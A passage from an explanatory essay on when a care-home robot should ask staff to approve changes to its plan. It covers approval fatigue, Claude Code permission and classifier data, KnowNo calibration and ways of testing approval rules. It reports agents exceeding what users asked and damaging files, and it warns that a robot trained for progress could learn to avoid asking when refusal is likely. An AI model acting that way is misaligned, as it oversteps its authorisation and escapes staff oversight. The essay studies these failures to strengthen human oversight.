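The formula compares asking with going ahead but leaves out blocking the change, which is a problem when approvers are inattentive. Suppose *r* is 0.05. The pad's product falls to 0.15, so the robot would scrub the table without asking, even though the expected loss is still 3. For the tea, the product is 19 and the robot would still ask, but asking would prevent only 19 of an expected loss of 380. In both cases, blocking the change is better, even if the table stays unwiped or the tea stays where it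 is. A change that could seriously hurt someone should therefore be outside the effect ceiling.

### The hidden cost of an extra question

So far *r* has been a fixed number, but each question may make people a little less careful with the next. Suppose two material changes (ones the approver should refuse) come up in every shift, and each causes a loss of 100 if it goes ahead. The table compares four rules, again with invented numbers.

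| Requests per shift | Material changes the robot asks about | *r* | Expected loss from material changes | Loss plus interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 of 2 | 0.85 | 115 | 118 |
| 5 | 2 of 2 | 0.8 | 40 | 45 |
| 20 | 2 of 2 | 0.5 | 100 | 120 |
| 60 | 2 of 2 | 0.2 | 160 | 220 |

Going from 5 requests to 20 adds 15 harmless questions and raises the total by 75, or 5 per question. The interruption accounts for only 1 of those 5, and the other 4 come from the approver's reduced attention to the questions that matter. A designer who counts only the time each question takes will therefore set *c* too low and ask too often.

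*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) studies the same effect in simulated sessions with software agents, where each request makes the next approval more likely. Cutting the number of requests helped only if the important ones remained. The ranking of the policies changed with the assumed strength of the fatigue, so it is worth looking for real measurements of it.

### How quickly people stop checking

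Coding agents provide the most direct measurement of *r*. Anthropic's agent Claude Code edits files and runs commands, and for a long time it asked users for approval before most of these actions. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. This rate doesn't show how carefully users read the requests, because most of the commands are probably safe.

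In an experiment reported in the same article, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

A classifier, a program that judges each action automatically, blocked 937 of the same commands. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 it missed, so adding their review would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

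Anthropic was arguing for replacing most requests with this classifier, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also knew they were in a study and had no code of their own at risk, which may have made them careless.

The fall in attention probably applies to robots too, but the percentages may differ. A kitchen robot might ask only three times in an afternoon, and a photograph of a walking frame is easier to judge than a line of code. But a care worker may be helping a resident when the request arrives. Making few requests doesn't guarantee careful reading either, since pilots in Hooey and colleagues' pooled studies missed at least half of the inappropriate clearances they received as text. An *r* of 0.8 is therefore optimistic, and a care home should measure its own.

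People seem to examine plans more carefully than single actions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. Attention can't explain the whole gap, because a plan offers more to disagree with and rejecting one may only mean asking for a revision. Still, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, found that most requests in current products show a raw one-line command, while plans and marked-up file changes give the reader much more information.

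Many users eventually stop the questions altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had turned on automatic approval, sometimes to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request didn't explain what the command would do to the files.

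A long run of approvals is weak evidence that people are happy with a kind of change. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests out of habit or under time pressure. If a robot widened its own tolerance after fifty approvals in a row, it might be relying on approvals that a person gave out of tiredness.

### Operators of several unmanned vehicles

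*The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Cummings, Clare and Hart, 2010) describes an experiment in which operators supervised a simulated team of vehicles searching for targets. Software kept producing new schedules and prompted the operators to consider one every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. Rapid replanning increased the operators' workload and made the whole team perform worse.

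In *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012) then gave 29 operators a dial for changing the interval. Each operator did three 15-minute sessions, one starting with an interval of 30 seconds, one with 45 and one with 120. Operators found the fewest targets and tracked them for the least time when they started at 30 seconds. They destroyed the most hostile targets when they started at 45.

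The operators used the dial in 62% of sessions but tended to stay near the interval they were given. They changed the 120-second setting most often, usually to get prompts sooner. Workload had differed between intervals when they were fixed, but it did not differ between the starting intervals when operators had the dial.

A robot designer can learn more about *c* than about *r* from these results, because Clare and colleagues measured how well the mission went, not whether operators accepted bad plans. The vehicles also kept following the last approved plan while the operator decided, whereas a robot whose sink is blocked may have to stop. And a 30- or 45-second interval means little for a robot that asks only when something changes. But the default matters for such a robot too, because people tend to stay near it. A care home could let staff choose when to receive questions that can wait,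 such as whether to use a different cloth, as long as the robot waits for their answer before taking those steps.

### KnowNo and calibrated asking

Another way to reduce questions is to have the robot ask only when it is unsure. A language model's stated confidence is a poor guide to this, since the model can be confidently wrong. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, introduced KnowNo, which uses past examples to work out how far to trust the model's confidence. The method works as follows:

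1. The model proposes four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model assigns a probability to each option.
3. The software keeps every option whose probability is above a threshold.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

The threshold comes from a statistical method called conformal prediction. The researchers collect *N* example situations and label the correct option in each. Example *i* gets the score *sᵢ* = 1 − *f*(*yᵢ*), where *f*(*yᵢ*) is the probability that the model gave to the correct option. For a permitted failure rate ε, the software sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position

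$$k=\lceil (N+1)(1-\varepsilon)\rceil$$

If that score is *q*, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − *q*. With 400 examples and ε = 0.15, *k* is 341. If the 341st score is 0.7, the threshold is 0.3. A robot that assigns a probability of 0.55 to the plastic jug and 0.35 to the glass jug keeps both and asks. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.05, it keeps only the plastic jug and goes ahead.

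This works because a new situation of the same sort is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. The chance that its score is no higher than the 341st is at least 341/401, or just over 85%, and in that case the correct option is among those the robot keeps. Ren and colleagues use a slightly stricter threshold so that they can reuse one set of examples for many new situations. For a job with several steps, they score each example by the step where the robot was least confident in the correct option, so the guarantee covers the whole job.

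In 50 trials, a robot arm sorted three toy food items by a simulated person's preferences, with a target success rate of 75%. With KnowNo, the robot succeeded in 74% of trials and asked for help in 58% of steps and 92% of trials. With a simpler method, whose threshold was adjusted to give the same planning success, it asked in 72% of steps and every trial. Without help, it succeeded in 38% of trials. In an office kitchen, another robot asked for help in 67% of trials with KnowNo and 81% with the simpler method.

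KnowNo reduced the number of questions, but the arm still asked in nine jobs out of ten. These tests used a language model from 2023, and with a better one the arm would presumably ask less often. KnowNo's guarantee assumes that the person always answers correctly, which amounts to setting *r* to 1.

### Work since KnowNo

KnowNo assumes the robot can carry out any step the person chooses. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) drop this assumption in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*. Their software samples ten possible movements, predicts the result of each and describes the results in words. A vision-language model then chooses among the descriptions or answers "none of the above". If one movement remains after calibration, the robot carries it out. If several options remain, the robot asks what the person meant. If only "none" remains, it asks the person to guide the arm.

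When the robot had to put a cup in one of two bins, people had to intervene in 6% of steps, compared with 10% when a person watched and stepped in at will, and 16% when the robot asked whenever several copies of its policy disagreed. How often the model asked depended heavily on the choice of confidence score. When Yuan and colleagues had the model reason step by step before rating its confidence, it often classed everything as ambiguous, and some versions asked for clarification nearly 100% of the time.

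Other researchers have moved the calibration closer to the robot's movements. *INSIGHT* (2025) triggers requests for help based on the uncertainty in each small piece of a vision-language-action model's output. It worked most reliably when people had labelled the training data in detail, and it used conformal prediction mainly as a baseline. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) sets the threshold for asking based on whether complete runs succeed, because one slightly doubtful movement can spoil a later step.

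A robot can also learn when a person's help is useful. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026), 20 people checked images while supervising a four-legged Spot robot as it explored outdoors. Under a fixed rule, the robot asked for help whenever it had barely moved for 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10 seconds. A learned policy instead predicted whether help would get the robot further.

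| Per 10-minute session | Fixed rule | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Requests that led to help and then progress | 47% | 63% |
| Area explored | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Workload score (lower is better) | 43.8 | 39.5 |

Fewer, better-timed requests helped here, but training an approval system the same way would be risky. The policy was rewarded for progress and penalized for requests whose answers led to no progress. Because a refusal usually stops progress, a robot trained this way could learn not to ask for approval when people are likely to refuse.

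### Certain of a step nobody approved

All these systems ask when the robot doubts what to do or whether it can do it. Whether a change needs approval is a separate matter, and the kitchen has examples of every combination:

| | Within the approval | Outside the approval |
|---|---|---|
| The planner is certain | Go round the chair | Move the walking frame to reach the sink |
| The planner is uncertain | Choose between two identical cloths in the drawer | Choose between moving the frame and asking a resident to move |

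The robot can pick either cloth without asking. But the planner may also give "move the frame" a probability of 0.99, and KnowNo would then let the robot go ahead. That probability would correctly reflect that moving the frame is the way to reach the sink, but it doesn't measure whether Mrs Hall can spare her frame.

Coding agents have the same problem. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that did more than asked without exceeding their permissions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a related failure in its classifier. In most of the misses that staff examined, the classifier correctly identified an action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as something the user had already consented to. For example, a user's request to "clean up" a proposed code change did not cover overwriting the code's history.

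Calibration could still help if the examples were about approval instead of task success. Suppose the monitor scores every change by how far it departs from the record, and staff collect 99 changes that should have needed approval. If the robot asks about every change that scores at least as high as the lowest of the 99, the chance of missing another change of the same sort is at most 1/(99 + 1), or 1%. The method sets no such limit on needless questions, and a single example with too low a score could lower the threshold so far that the robot asked about everything.

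### Testing the rule before use

A care home can compare rules by two error rates. The rate of wrongly kept approvals is the share of material changes that the rule lets through. The rate of wrongly voided approvals is the share of harmless changes that make the robot stop and ask. Staff should decide which changes are material before they see how the rule classifies them. If they disagree about a case, the record probably needs another entry.

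**Paired cases.** Each pair should differ in one fact that matters:

| Harmless | Material |
|---|---|
| The plastic jug has moved 0.2 m and is empty | The plastic jug has moved 0.2 m and contains hot water |
| A 0.3 m detour where the resident is 1.6 m from the route | The same detour where the resident is 1.3 m from it |
| A frame stands beside the route | The same frame blocks the sink, and the robot plans to move it |

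A rule that gives both halves of a pair the same answer has missed the fact that distinguishes them. The harmless half has to be a near miss, because Zhu and Wang's easy benign cases couldn't separate good monitors from crude ones. Testers should also read the failures before counting them. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, language models acting as approvers wrongly refused 16% of harmless near misses, but only about 2% when refusals caused by placeholders in the test material were excluded.

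**Error rates on real changes.** Anthropic tested its classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own employees' agents and on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorized. A quick filter alone blocked 8.5% of the ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the unauthorized ones. Adding a slower check of the actions the filter flagged lowered the first rate to 0.4% but raised the second to 17%.

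Suppose a robot had the same error rates over 1,000 changes, 10 of them material. The quick filter would produce about 84 needless requests and miss 0.7 material changes on average. The full version would produce about 4 and miss 1.7. With the quick filter, staff would answer about 80 more needless requests to review one more material change. With *c* = 1 and *r* = 0.8, that is worthwhile only if a missed change costs more than about 96. The extra requests would be worthwhile for the tea but not for the scouring pad, which is a reason to use different thresholds for different kinds of change.

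A small test can make a rule look more reliable than it is. A rule that catches all 50 material changes in a test could still miss nearly 6% of such changes in the long run, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 material changes without a miss.

**Replays of logged runs.** Software can apply a new rule to last month's logs and count how many requests staff would have received. Staff should also label a sample of the changes that the rule let through, to find approvals it wrongly kept. A replay is reliable only up to the point where the new rule would have stopped the robot, because later events would have gone differently. A simulator can estimate what would have happened next. Jiang and colleagues ran each of 40 simulated situations twice from nearly the same state, once with human help and once without, and found that help added 7.7 m² of exploration.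 A care home's supplier could run similar pairs with and without a hold.

**Very quick approvals.** The better of the two requests about Mrs Hall's frame is well over a hundred words long, so nobody can read it in a second or two. The log should record how long each answer took, and someone should review the fastest approvals. A quick answer isn't always careless, since the staff member may have been standing next to the frame. Planted requests measure *r* more reliably. As in Anthropic's experiment, the robot occasionally shows a request that staff ought to refuse, and does nothing if they approve it. Staff should know that these tests happen, and they should be rare because they also take up staff's attention.

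### Signs that a rule is too strict or too loose

Once the rule is in use, the home can watch for these signs:

| Too strict | Too loose |
|---|---|
| Staff approve nearly everything, often within two seconds | Staff find out about changes afterwards, from residents or from the log |
| The same question comes back every day and gets the same answer | Staff often stop the robot by hand when it hasn't asked anything |
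| Staff look for ways to switch requests off | The robot hardly ever asks, even in a crowded room |
| The robot spends much of a job waiting | The robot asks only about changes so bad that staff refuse nearly all of them |

A high approval rate can mean that most of the questions are needless, that staff have stopped reading them, or, often, both. If staff catch the planted requests, the home can safely add the most common harmless change to the list of agreed alternatives. If staff miss them, the home should send fewer requests and word them better before relying on any of the answers.

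### The six kitchen deviations

The table applies the finished procedure to the six cases. It uses the revised subgoal entry, which lets the robot interleave the two jobs, and assumes there is a clean cloth in the drawer.

| Deviation | Ruling | Reason | Request or log entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Detour of 0.3 m round a chair | Approval stands | Within the route tolerance and far enough from residents | Log: detour round chair |
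| 2. Route 0.5 m behind a resident | Blocked, approval suspended | Breaks the 1.0 m limit | Request: wait for the approved route, or end the job? |
| 3. Glass jug of hot tea | Blocked, approval suspended | Too heavy, hot, full and breakable | Request: which jug should the robot carry? |
| 4. Scouring pad for the cloth | Pad blocked, approval stands | The record lists a cloth from the drawer instead | Log: pad rejected, cloth taken from drawer |
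| 5. Moving the walking frame | Blocked, approval suspended | A resident's belonging that the record doesn't cover | Request: may the robot move Mrs Hall's frame? |
| 6. Jug to the sink before wiping the table | Approval stands | Same objects and effects, in a permitted order | Log: order changed |

The total is three requests and three log entries. Staff would get five requests if the original subgoal entry were kept and the drawer were empty, six if any change voided the approval, and none if they had approved only the goal.
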